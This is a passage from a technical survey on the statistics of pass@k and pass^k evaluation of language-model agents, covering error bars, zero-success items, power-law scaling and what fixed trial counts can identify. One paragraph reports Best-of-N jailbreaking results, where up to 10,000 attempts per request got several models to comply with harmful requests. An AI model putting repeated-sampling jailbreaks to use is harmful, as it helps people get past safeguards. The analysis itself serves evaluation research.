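The simplest correct method is to compute the estimate for each item, then divide the standard deviation of these estimates by √M. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* does this for its pass@k curves. It describes the resulting error bars as variation across problems rather than across repeated generations, but they include both, because each item's estimate is itself noisy. Adding the noise within items separately would count it twice.

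Li and colleagues avoid this double counting in their confidence intervals for pass@1 on Thinkingbox. They use a bootstrap, which creates many artificial benchmarks by drawing items at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. They keep all 20 outcomes for each drawn item together. The spread of average success across the artificial benchmarks gives the interval.

### How much agent scores move between runs

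The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues shows the noise on a fixed benchmark. Across their twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the standard deviation of a single run's score on the same 500 items ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. An improvement of two points from one run to another can therefore easily be chance. At the median level of noise, they calculate that detecting a true two-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. (This assumes a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

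We can also use their numbers to roughly estimate the two sources of variance. One agent, DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold, averaged 34.4%. Its single runs scored between 31.6% and 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If trials are independent, the variance of one run's score is E[p(1 − p)]/500, so E[p(1 − p)] is about 0.015² × 500, or 0.11. The total variance of a single outcome is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23, so about half of it is noise within items and the other half is variation between items.

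With ten runs, the standard error of this agent's score on the 500 items is about 0.5 percentage points. If the 500 items are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error of the score as an estimate for that population is about 1.6 points. Benchmark authors often select items deliberately or take several from the same source, so even 1.6 points may be too small.

When two agents attempt the same items, evaluators should compare them item by item, because a hard item lowers both scores. The standard error of the difference may still cover only the tested items, or it may also cover new ones. Milletarì and Kundu compare one model before and after fine-tuning and report a gain of 0.145 in banking support, with a standard error of 0.012. With 20 trials per item for each version, noise within items would by itself produce a standard error of about that size. The same is true of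 the other four business areas, so these standard errors seem to describe the gain on the tested items. The uncertainty about new banking tasks is probably larger, since training helped on 69 of the 104 items and hurt on 28.

### When an item has no successes

If c = 0, the estimate of pass@k is 0 for every k up to n. The estimated standard error is also 0, because substituting c/n = 0 into the variance formula makes every term 0. As Milletarì and Kundu note, these two zeros don't establish that p is 0.

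If all n trials of a task fail, we can still estimate how large its success probability p could be. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this value is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any smaller p would produce n failures more than 5% of the time, so we can't rule it out at the usual 95% level.

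| Trials, all failed | Largest plausible p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

At this upper limit, the item's true pass@n is 95%, although its estimate is 0. Similarly, the estimates for an item with n successes are all 1, but its p could be as low as about 1 − 3/n.

The estimator is still unbiased, because unbiasedness only concerns the average over repeated experiments. An item with p = 0.14 fails all 20 trials about 5% of the time, and the estimate of pass@20 is then 0. In the other 95% of experiments the estimate is 1, so it averages 0.95, but any single estimate describes the item poorly.

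To deal with the problem while building the retail part of τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each item more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected all items with few or no successes. Inspection can reveal a faulty item, but if the item is sound, 40 failures in 40 trials are still consistent with a p as high as about 0.07.

A Bayesian estimate, such as the one in scorio, avoids the zeros. By default, scorio treats every p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the trials. If all 20 trials fail, the expected value of p is 1/22, or about 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.04, which is more sensible than an estimate of 0 with no uncertainty.

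The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, though. For the same item, the method gives a pass@20 of 20/41, or 0.49. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 20 trials on 222 of the 507 Thinkingbox items. Under the Bayesian method, these items would add 21 percentage points to the overall pass@20. If many of them are impossible for the agent, this is far too high.

The limit of about 3/n also applies to each item separately. GPT-5.4 failed all 20 trials on 45 Thinkingbox items. Any one of these items could have p = 0.14, but they can't plausibly all have it. GPT-5.4 would fail all 20 trials on such an item only 5% of the time, so it would take about 900 of them to produce 45 with no successes, and the benchmark has only 507 items. The counts for the whole benchmark therefore give a tighter upper limit on p for these 45 items as a group than the trials on any single item do.

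## Why pass@k can follow a power law, and what its exponent measures

On a single item, the probability that all k trials fail declines exponentially with k, because each further trial multiplies it by the same factor. If the success probability p is 0.1, the probability of joint failure is 0.9^k, which is 35% for k = 10 and 0.003% for k = 100. The average over a whole benchmark, R(k), often declines far more slowly. It falls roughly as a power of k, so each doubling of k multiplies it by about the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, February 2025) attributes this slower decline to the items with very small success probabilities.

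### The observations

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at mathematics and coding problems. They call pass@k "coverage" and modelled its logarithm as a power of k. They took the formula from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which used it to relate success on coding problems to the computing power used in training. Brown and colleagues describe their evidence as early and their fits as less exact than the fits for training. The worst fit was on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of problems for a proof assistant.

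Schaeffer and colleagues refitted part of these data, covering seven open models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Each model had made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The fitted formula was

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

and the exponent b rose with model size, from 0.194 to 0.370.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, where a "success" is an attempt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, stopping at the first success. For six models, the refitted exponents ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. For a seventh, Llama 3 8B Instruct, failure fell faster than any power law. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exponents are of historical interest.

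The fits describe −log(pass@k) rather than R(k). The two are nearly equal when R(k) is small, because −log(1 − x) ≈ x for small x. For the largest Pythia model, the fitted curve gives a pass@10,000 of 87%, so −log(pass@k) is 0.136 and R(k) is 0.127. For the smallest, pass@10,000 is 26%, so −log(pass@k) is 1.34 and R(k) is 0.74. The smallest model's R(k) falls from 96% to 74% between 100 and 10,000 attempts, which gives an average exponent of about 0.06, compared with 0.19 for −log(pass@k). The theory below concerns large k and small R(k), so it doesn't explain why the formula fits the smallest models so well.

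### How exponentials add up to a power law

Suppose half of all items have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on, with the share halving each time p falls by a factor of ten. Joint failure then changes with k as follows.

| k | R(k) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 |

Between k = 10 and k = 100, the items with p = 0.1 practically stop contributing to R(k). By k = 1,000, the items with p = 0.01 have practically stopped too. Each group's contribution shrinks exponentially with k, but a harder group half its size always remains. Every tenfold increase in k therefore halves R(k), so R(k) follows a power law with exponent log₁₀(2), or about 0.30.

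Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted the failure curve of each item separately and found the exponential decline they expected. This check is weaker than it seems because they calculated the curves with the estimator from the previous section, which uses only the number of successes. For k well below n, it gives something close to (1 − c/n)^k even if earlier trials influenced later ones. A better reason to expect exponential decline on each item is that Brown and colleagues drew every attempt independently.

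### Deriving the exponent

Suppose that for small x, the share of items with a success probability of at most x is

F([0,x]) ≈ C·x^α,

where C and α are positive constants. The *tail exponent* α describes how quickly items become rarer as p approaches 0, so a smaller α means more very hard items. For large k,

R(k) ≈ C·Γ(α+1)·k^(−α).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers in between, so that Γ(α+1) = α! when α is a whole number.

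*More Bang for the Buck* has a short derivation for the case where F has a density f. Differentiating C·x^α gives f(p) ≈ αC·p^(α−1) near zero. R(k) is the integral of (1 − p)^k·f(p) from 0 to 1.

1. Pick a small threshold δ. Items with p above δ contribute at most (1 − δ)^k to R(k). This falls exponentially, so for large k we can ignore them.
2. For the remaining items, substitute z = kp, so that p = z/k and dp = dz/k. The powers of k combine to k^(−α), which leaves R(k) ≈ αC·k^(−α) × ∫ (1 − z/k)^k · z^(α−1) dz, with z running from 0 to kδ.
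3. As k grows, (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z) and the upper limit goes to infinity. The integral approaches ∫ e^(−z)·z^(α−1) dz, which is the definition of Γ(α).
4. Since αΓ(α) = Γ(α+1), the result follows.

Schaeffer and colleagues include an error term: if the density deviates from a pure power by a relative amount of order p^θ, the power law for R(k) has a relative error of order k^(−θ), or 1/k if θ is larger than 1. When θ is small, the power law becomes accurate only at very large k.

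The quantity z is the expected number of successes in k trials on an item. All k trials are very unlikely to fail together if z is 10, and very likely to if z is 0.1. R(k) therefore depends almost entirely on items with p around 1/k or below. When α is at most 1, Γ(α+1) lies between 0.88 and 1, so R(k) is roughly the share of items with p below 1/k.

The smaller α is, the further below 1/k the important items lie. If α = 1, only about 5% of joint failures come from items with p above 3/k, and about 10% come from items with p below 0.1/k. If α = 0.35, half of the joint failures come from items with p below about 0.11/k. At k = 10,000, the agent succeeds on those items less than once in 90,000 trials.

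### The uniform and beta cases

If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then F([0,x]) = x, so C and α are both 1 and the formula gives R(k) ≈ 1/k. The exact value is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k+1). At k = 100, the uniform population has a joint failure rate of about 1%, and the 3% of items with p below 0.03 account for 95% of it. Any continuous density with a finite, non-zero value at p = 0 also has exponent 1. An exponent below 1, as in all the fits above, requires a density that grows without limit as p approaches 0.

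The beta distribution can have any positive exponent. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1), and

R(k) = Γ(a+b)·Γ(b+k) / (Γ(b)·Γ(a+b+k)) ≈ (Γ(a+b)/Γ(b))·k^(−a).

Near p = 0, the factor (1 − p)^(b−1) is close to 1, so the power law's exponent is the first parameter, a. The second parameter, b, affects only the constant in front.

The approximation can be poor when k is small. For the Beta(9,1) population from the comparison of three agents with the same average, the approximation is 362,880/k^9, which is 0.0027 at k = 8. The true R(8) is 0.00004.

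Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, used the beta model to explain the curves of Brown and colleagues before Schaeffer and colleagues published their theorem. In Levi's notation, p is the probability of *failure*, so β is the hard-item exponent. The fits put β at about 0.35 and the other parameter between 2 and 20, which implies average success rates of only about 2% to 15%. With 0.35 for the exponent and 5 for the other parameter, R(k) is 34% at k = 100 and still 7% at k = 10,000.

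### What the exponent measures

The exponent α describes how quickly the number of hard items falls as the definition of "hard" becomes stricter. With α = 1, a tenth of the items with p below 0.001 also have p below 0.0001. With α = 0.35, 45% of them do.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that under a power law, halving the joint failure R(k) requires multiplying the number of trials by 2^(1/α). This factor is 2 for α = 1, about 7 for α = 0.35 and 32 for α = 0.2. Under exponential decline, each halving requires only a fixed number of additional trials.

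An exponent of 1 or less also makes the average number of trials until the first success infinite. An item needs more than k trials exactly when the first k all fail, so the average across items is R(0) + R(1) + R(2) + .... When the terms shrink like k^(−α), this sum is finite only if α exceeds 1. The overall average can therefore be infinite even if each item's own average, 1/p, is finite. Evaluators who record how many attempts an agent needs may find that the mean keeps rising as they add items.

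*More Bang for the Buck* concludes that an agent solves more items if it tries each one once and then keeps going back through the unsolved ones. With a large enough supply of items, the number solved grows in proportion to t, the total number of trials. If the agent instead works on each item until it succeeds before moving on, the number solved grows only like t^α. With α = 0.35, ten times as many trials solve only 2.2 times as many items, because the agent keeps getting stuck on hard ones.

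The size of R(k) depends on C as well as the exponent. In the jailbreak data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash have similar exponents, 0.312 and 0.303, but different values of C. According to the fitted curves, at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds on about 82% of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The exponent also depends on the agent, the setup and the set of items. Brown and colleagues found that curves from the same model family have similar shapes once they are shifted along the logarithmic k-axis. If the curves differed only by such a shift, a larger model would multiply every small p by the same factor, which would change a but not b. Among the Pythia models b nearly doubles, so their curves have only approximately the same shape. The larger models seem to have gained most on the hardest items.

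### From the curve back to the items

Conversely, a power law in R(k) implies a power law in the share of hard items. Schaeffer and colleagues state that if −log(pass@k) approaches A·k^(−b) for large k, then the density of p near zero approaches (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1). They assume that no items have p exactly 0, that the density is continuous near zero, and that it has no "pathological oscillations".

The last condition matters more than its wording suggests. The proof shows that the integral of the density from 0 to about 1/k must shrink at a certain rate as k grows. It then concludes that the density must follow the matching power, but the integral alone doesn't imply this. For example, a density proportional to p·(1 + ½·sin(1/p)) near zero is continuous, but it oscillates ever faster as p approaches 0 and never approaches a constant multiple of p. The oscillations cancel in the integral, so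 R(k) still follows a power law with exponent 2.

The converse is safer as a statement about shares of items, because it then needs no assumption about a density. Karamata's Tauberian theorem shows that if R(k) approaches A·k^(−α) as k goes to infinity, then F([0,x]) approaches (A/Γ(α+1))·x^α as x goes to 0. Either version depends on the behaviour of R(k) in the limit of large k, and what can be learned from a finite number of trials is a separate question.

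### When the power law fails

The table shows R(k) for a uniform population and three variations on it. In the last column, 1% of items come from a separate distribution, in which the share with p below x is x^0.2.

| k | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Uniform from 0.05 to 1 | 99% uniform, 1% with p = 0 | 99% uniform, 1% with exponent 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.00006 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
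| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 5 × 10^−26 | 0.011 | 0.0033 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 2 × 10^−227 | 0.010 | 0.0016 |

If no item has p near zero, R(k) falls exponentially. For example, if every item has p of at least 0.05, R(k) can't exceed 0.95^k. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain why Llama 3 8B Instruct is an exception to the power law, since attackers succeeded on all 159 requests within the permitted number of attempts. The explanation is plausible, but the attackers' success only shows that none of these requests had a p far below 1/10,000. A much larger set might have included harder requests.

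R(k) can also fall faster than any power of k but slower than exponentially. For example, if F([0,x]) behaves like e^(−1/x), some items are arbitrarily hard, but they are so rare that R(k) falls roughly like e^(−2√k).

**Impossible items.** If a share of items has p = 0, R(k) levels off at that share. Broken items and faulty graders have the same effect. *When More Sampling Hurts* treats this plateau as a limit on what the model can do, which more sampling can't remove. Levi allows for it by multiplying pass@k by a factor below 1, but Levi's "inference loss" counts only the part of joint failure that declines, so it goes to zero even when R(k) doesn't.

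A few impossible items can make the exponent look too small. In the population with 1% of items at p = 0, the possible items have an exponent of 1. But R(k) for the whole population falls only from 0.020 to 0.011 between k = 100 and k = 1,000, which looks like a power law with exponent 0.26. Beyond that, R(k) levels off at 0.01 because the impossible items are never solved.

**Two power laws.** When groups of items have different exponents, the smallest exponent determines how R(k) falls at large enough k, however few items have it. In the last column, the apparent exponent between k = 10 and k = 100 is 0.85, because the uniform items still produce most of the joint failures. Beyond about k = 350, the 1% of items with exponent 0.2 produce most of them. Extending the line through k = 10 and k = 100 to k = 10,000 would therefore give an R(k) of 0.00027, almost six times too low.

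A fixed benchmark also has a hardest item, and once k is well above 1/p for that item, R(k) falls exponentially again. With Levi's exponent of 0.35 and the other parameter at 5, the hardest of 128 randomly drawn items would typically have a p of around 10^−7, so the power law could continue for millions of trials.

### A power law without hard items

Differences between items aren't the only possible source of a power law. Levi also considers a model in which every item has the same failure probability q, but successive trials are less and less independent. The k trials then count as only

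1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + ... + 1/k^κ

independent ones, where κ controls how quickly new trials lose their value. For κ = 1, this sum is close to the natural logarithm of k plus 0.58. Raising q to that power gives a constant times k^(−ln(1/q)), which is a power law even though no item is harder than any other.

Levi found that both models reproduce the curves of Brown and colleagues well, and presented the correlated-trials model as an effective description rather than a mechanism. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the average curve which explanation is right, but in this case we can tell from the sampling procedure. If each attempt starts afresh and leaves nothing behind, the thousandth can't be less independent than the tenth, so differences between items are the natural explanation. For agents that share files, caches or an overloaded server, a power law is weaker evidence of hard items.

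### Why there might be so many hard items

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that success probabilities may have this kind of tail because benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty, or because researchers are more likely to publish interesting patterns such as power laws. If the second explanation is right, power laws are overrepresented among published curves.

Tasks with many steps suggest another reason. Suppose an agent has to complete L steps in a row and succeeds at each with probability r, so that p = r^L. If the lengths L follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the share of items with p below x is x^α, with

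α = 1 / (m·ln(1/r)).

For r = 0.9 and an average of 30 steps, α is 0.32, which is close to many of the fitted values. Raising r to 0.95 doubles α to 0.65, so a modest gain in reliability per step can remove much of the hard-item tail. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents can recover from mistakes.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies the effect of training in a simplified linear model that can be solved mathematically. Each test item has a precision τ, and the typical random error in its answer is proportional to 1/√τ. A trial succeeds if the answer falls within a small tolerance of the target. Once the model's systematic error is negligible, p is proportional to √τ on the noisiest items. If the share of items with precision below t behaves like t^s, the tail exponent is therefore 2s. Until the systematic error becomes negligible,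 the exponent also depends on how far training has progressed.

Common training methods may do little to improve success on the hardest problems. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that one version of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models, weights each training problem in proportion to p(1 − p). A problem with p = 0.5 therefore gets 250 times the weight of one with p = 0.001. This fits Milletarì and Kundu's result that fine-tuning greatly raised a model's average success but barely changed its pass@20. Gains on easier problems can still carry over to hard ones, so the weights alone don't determine how training changes α.

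### Pass^k and the other end of the distribution

Swapping success and failure turns the whole argument around. If the share of items with p of at least 1 − x is approximately D·x^γ for small x, then for large k

pass^k ≈ D·Γ(γ+1)·k^(−γ).

The exponent γ measures how many items lie near p = 1. In the beta model, γ is the second parameter, b. For Beta(9,1), pass^k therefore falls only as 1/k, while R(k) falls as 1/k^9.

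The decline of pass^k therefore gives no exponent for the hard items. Pass^k falls like 1/k under both Beta(0.3,1) and Beta(3,1), but R(k) falls like k^(−0.3) under the first and k^(−3) under the second. The two pass^k curves have different constants, 0.3 and 3, and someone who knew that p followed a beta distribution could use them to work out the exponent of R(k). That inference depends on the assumed shape, because the hard items themselves barely affect pass^k. Suppose 10% of an agent's items have p = 0.1, and a change in the setup makes them all impossible. Pass^5 falls by 0.0001 percentage points, while R(100) rises by 10 percentage points.

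## What a fixed number of trials per item can identify

The tail exponent describes R(k) as k grows without limit, but evaluators run only a fixed number of trials per item. After n trials on each item, they know what share of items had 0, 1, ..., n successes. These shares form the *count distribution*. Suppose for now that evaluators have tested enough items to know the shares exactly. They then know R(k) for every k up to n, but generally only a range for each larger k.

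### Why n trials give n moments

The share of items with c successes in n trials is

q(c) = C(n,c) × E[p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c)].

Like any score computed from n trials, each share depends only on the first n moments of F. The shares also determine the moments. For every j up to n,

E[p^j] = the sum over c of q(c) × C(c,j)/C(n,j),

which is the usual pass^j estimator applied to exact shares. Two difficulty distributions therefore produce the same count distribution exactly when their first n moments agree. R(k) is a combination of the first k moments, so the count distribution fixes it for every k up to n.

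To show that it doesn't fix R(k) beyond n, we need two distributions with the same first n moments and different values of R(k). Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, a preprint from September, construct such a pair for every k above n. They start from the uniform density, which is 1 everywhere, and add a small wave to get 1 + ε·W(p). W is a shifted Legendre polynomial of degree n + 1. It stays between −1 and 1, so the new density is never negative if ε is below 1. Multiplying W by any polynomial of degree n or less and integrating from 0 to 1 gives zero, so the wave leaves the first n moments and the whole count distribution unchanged. But (1 − p)^k has a higher degree when k exceeds n, and R(k) moves up or down by

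ε × (k!)² / ((k−n−1)! × (k+n+2)!),

which is never zero. For n = 2, W(p) is 20p³ − 30p² + 12p − 1, and R(3) falls from 0.25 to 0.25 − ε/140.

This limit holds for any number of items. A million items with 20 trials each would let us estimate the first 20 moments very precisely but would leave the 21st undetermined. Adding items makes the estimated count distribution more precise, but determining R(k) for larger k requires more trials per item.

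In 1921, Felix Hausdorff studied which sequences of numbers can be the moments of a distribution between 0 and 1. An infinite sequence of moments determines such a distribution, but a finite one usually doesn't. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) recount in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that the psychologist F. M. Lord faced the same question with test scores in the 1960s. He wanted the distribution of many people's chances of answering correctly, when each person had answered only a few questions. His people correspond to our items, and his questions to our trials. Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, credit Teicher (1963) with the result that n trials per item identify only the first n moments, however many items there are. Wood (1999) examined when the distribution that best fits such counts is unique.

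The same problem arises in studies of HIV diversity within patients, some of which have fewer than ten viral sequences per patient. In *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling*, Peng, Stijven and colleagues (2026) prove that if the number of sequences per patient is bounded, the average patient's distribution of a viral feature can't be determined, even with unlimited patients. They suggest collecting more sequences per patient or assuming something about how patients differ. Evaluators can likewise run more trials per item or assume something about how p varies across items. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) make such an assumption in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, where their forecasts use a beta distribution for p to supply the missing moments.

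### Two trials per item, by hand

Suppose evaluators try every item twice and find a pass@1 of 1/2 and a pass^2 of 1/3. A third of the items then have no successes, a third have one and a third have two. At least three populations fit:

| Population | R(2) | R(3) | R(10) | R(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/3 on 3/4 of items, p = 1 on the rest | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.013 | 2 × 10^−18 |
| p uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
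| p = 0 on 1/4 of items, p = 2/3 on the rest | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

In the first population, the mean is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/2 and the second moment is 3/4 × 1/9 + 1/4 = 1/3. In the last, the mean is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 and the second moment is 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3. The three populations agree exactly on two trials and begin to differ at the third. By the hundredth, failure on every trial is practically impossible in the first population but happens on a quarter of the items in the last.

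No population with these two moments can have a lower R(k) than the first one. To see why, write

(1 − p)^k = (1 − p) × (1 − p)^(k−1).

The second factor is a convex function of p, so it lies on or above its tangent at p = 1/3. Replacing it with the tangent gives a quadratic in p that never exceeds (1 − p)^k. The average of a quadratic depends only on the first two moments, so it is the same for every population that fits the counts, and R(k) is at least this average. In the first population, R(k) equals this average because the quadratic equals (1 − p)^k at p = 1/3, where the tangent touches the curve, and at p = 1, where both are zero. The lower end is therefore 3/4 × (2/3)^k.

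A similar argument shows that the last population has the highest possible R(k). The formula for a geometric sum gives

1 − (1 − p)^k = p × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + ... + (1 − p)^(k−1)].

The bracket is convex too, so it lies on or above its tangent at p = 2/3. Replacing it with the tangent again gives a quadratic whose average the counts determine, and pass@k can't be lower than that average. The quadratic equals an item's pass@k at p = 0 and p = 2/3, the only values in the last population, so its average is that population's pass@k. R(k) therefore can't exceed 1/4 + 3/4 × (1/3)^k.

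Any mixture of the first and last populations has the same two moments, and varying the proportions gives every value of R(k) between theirs. The set of R(100) values compatible with a perfectly known count distribution, called the *identified interval*, therefore runs from 2 × 10^−18 to 0.25.

Singh and Singh use the general version of this result for even n. The two ends of the interval come from populations with n/2 + 1 different values of p, which include p = 0 at the upper end and p = 1 at the lower end. When the true population is uniform, the share of impossible items at the upper end is 1/(n/2 + 1)², which is 25% for n = 2, 0.8% for n = 20 and 0.09% for n = 64. More trials per item therefore narrow the interval considerably but never close it.

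### Identical counts at n = 64 with different tails

Even 64 trials per item do not always determine the shape of the tail. Singh and Singh give several pairs of populations that have identical count distributions at n = 64 but whose tails differ in ways that matter for large k.

In one pair of populations, R(k) declines as a power law in the first and exponentially in the second. The first population is uniform, so R(k) = 1/(k+1). The second has only 33 values of p, chosen by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a method for replacing an integral with a weighted sum. The sum is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 65, so the first 64 moments of the two populations agree. The smallest of the 33 values is about 0.0013, and 0.33% of the items have it. At k = 1,000, R(k) is about 0.0010 in the uniform population and 0.0009 in the other. At k = 10,000, it is 0.0001 in the uniform population and about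 8 × 10^−9 in the other, where even the hardest items have almost certainly produced a success by then.

Smooth densities can also give the same counts but have different tail exponents, so the problem isn't limited to unusual sets of success probabilities. Under the density 2p, the share of items with p below x is x², so α = 2. Adding a small multiple ε of the wave W, with the sign chosen so that it is positive at p = 0, leaves the counts unchanged. But the share of items below x is now close to εx for very small x, so α = 1. The density stays non-negative as long as ε is at most 1/((n+1)(n+2)), or 0.00023 for n = 64. At this maximum ε, the two curves of R(k) are practically identical at k = 1,000, but at k = 100,000 joint failure is about twelve times as common in the population with α = 1.

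Knowing the exponent α wouldn't determine R(k) at large k either, because n trials per item also leave the constant C in F([0,x]) ≈ Cx^α undetermined. If we add 0.8·W(p) to the uniform density at n = 64, α remains 1 but C falls from 1 to 0.2. R(1,000) changes by about 1%, but R(10,000) falls by half, and for still larger k, R(k) approaches a fifth of its value under the uniform density.

The fitted exponents of the previous section therefore depend either on very large n or on an assumption about the shape of F. In all these examples, the counts do constrain R(k) for k somewhat beyond n. For the uniform population at n = 64, Singh and Singh calculate an identified interval of 0.00091 to 0.00111 for R(1,000), whose true value is 0.0010. For R(10,000), the same method gives about 6 × 10^−9 to 0.0009. The error is therefore at most about 11% at k = 1,000, which is about fifteen times n, but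 the interval covers five orders of magnitude at k = 10,000.

### Intervals for real benchmarks

To see how wide the intervals are for realistic populations, Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' public data, which has 10,000 samples per problem. They chose four cases, all with Meta's Llama 3 models. Two use competition problems from MATH, one uses GSM8K (school math word problems) and one uses CodeContests (competitive programming). They treated each problem's observed success rate as its exact p and calculated the count distribution that unlimited such problems would produce with 16 or 64 trials each. They then asked which values of R(1,000) are compatible with that distribution.

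| Benchmark and model | R(1,000) in the data | Interval from n = 16 | Interval from n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B model | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B model | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B model | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B model | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

At n = 16, the upper end of the interval is 1.5 times the lower end for CodeContests, about 2 times for GSM8K, 183 times for the smaller model on MATH and more than 2,600 times for the larger one. At n = 64, both MATH intervals have a relative width of only 3% to 4%, and the other two have almost no width.

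These intervals assume noise-free counts, which would require unlimited items, so they aren't confidence intervals. No benchmark comes close to that, and a laboratory that ran 64 trials on each of 128 problems would not get intervals nearly as narrow as those in the last column. For the smaller model on MATH, 33% of problems would have no success in 16 trials, and with 128 randomly drawn problems, the standard error of that share is 4 percentage points. The preprint's numerical checks also suggest that the narrow intervals require very high precision. With ordinary 16-digit arithmetic, the calculation failed in all four cases at n = 32 and n = 64. At n = 64, even 50 digits were enough in only two of the four.

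The first column is also uncertain, because 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems had no success in 10,000 samples and the table sets p = 0 for them. When Singh and Singh used a common alternative, adding half a success and half a failure to every problem's record, R(1,000) fell from 71.3% to 67.8%. Even 10,000 trials per problem leave some doubt about k = 1,000 when so many problems are never solved.

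The GSM8K interval is so narrow because one of the 127 problems had 13 successes in 10,000 samples and all the others had success rates above 20%. After a few dozen trials, practically all the joint failures come from this one problem. How R(k) falls between, say, k = 30 and k = 60 then reveals both that problem's share and its p. On MATH, several hard problems with different values of p contribute to R(1,000), so separating them takes more moments.

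As a rough rule, the contribution to R(k) is hardest to estimate for items with p between 1/k and 1/n. An item with p well below 1/n fails all n trials almost every time, so its exact p hardly affects the counts, but that p still matters for R(k) if it is around 1/k or above. However, the share of joint failures from these items doesn't determine the width of the interval. In the GSM8K data, the share is 100% and the interval is a single point.

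More surprisingly, the *easy* items also affect the width of the interval. In a synthetic test, Singh and Singh fixed nine hard items and varied only the other 119, all with p of at least 0.2. R(1,000) stayed the same to 40 digits. At n = 16, the upper end of the interval was 94% above the lower end when the easy items had p between 0.45 and 0.6, and 27 times the lower end when they were spread between 0.2 and 0.825. As in the tangent argument for n = 2, the bounds come from polynomials of degree n that have to follow (1 − p)^k closely wherever there are items. Easy items spread across a wide range use up much of the polynomial's flexibility, leaving less for the hard ones.

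### When the counts determine everything

Some count distributions are consistent with only one F, and so determine R(k) for every k. With two trials per item, this happens in two cases. If pass^2 equals the square of pass@1, the variance of p is zero, so every item has the same p. If pass^2 equals pass@1, no item ever gives one success and one failure, so every p is 0 or 1.

More generally, a population with d different values of p, all strictly between 0 and 1, is the only one that fits its counts once n is at least 2d. Take the earlier example with p = 0.2 on three quarters of the items and p = 0.8 on the rest. The polynomial

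(p − 0.2)² × (p − 0.8)²

has degree 4, so four trials per item determine its average. It is never negative, and it is zero only at 0.2 and 0.8. If its average is exactly zero, no other values of p can occur, and the mean then fixes the share of each.

A real evaluation can't establish that the polynomial's average is exactly zero. Suppose the evaluators know only that it is below 0.0001. The polynomial equals 0.0256 at p = 0, so up to 0.4% of the items could be impossible. Those items would account for almost all of R(k) at k = 100, since the items with p = 0.2 contribute only about 10^−10. Singh and Singh are right not to infer a unique solution from a calculation that only comes close to establishing one.

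Near-uniqueness can still be useful when the question is about where most of F's mass lies. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) examines whether p, the probability that a puppy is male, varies between litters of dogs. In about 8,000 litters from the Norwegian Kennel Club, the estimated mean of p was 0.497 and the estimated second moment was 0.249. The square of the mean is 0.247, which leaves very little variance, so nearly all litters must have p close to one half.

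### Fixed benchmarks with labelled items

The theorem treats the items as random draws from a population, but most benchmarks are fixed lists of labelled items. In a fixed list, each item i has its own success probability p_i, and its success count follows a binomial distribution that depends only on p_i. Different values of p_i give different distributions, so if we knew the exact distribution of every item's count, we would know every p_i and could calculate R(k) for any k. Singh and Singh acknowledge this and restrict their claim to the pooled case.

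The distinction helps evaluators less than it seems to, because they see only one count for each item. Learning the distribution of that count would require repeating all n trials many times, which amounts to increasing n. If an item fails all 20 of its trials, p could be 0 or 0.1, whether or not the item has a label. In the pooled case, evaluators can estimate the count distribution as precisely as they like by adding items without changing n, so it makes sense to ask what knowing that distribution would determine.

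### A bound for a finite number of items

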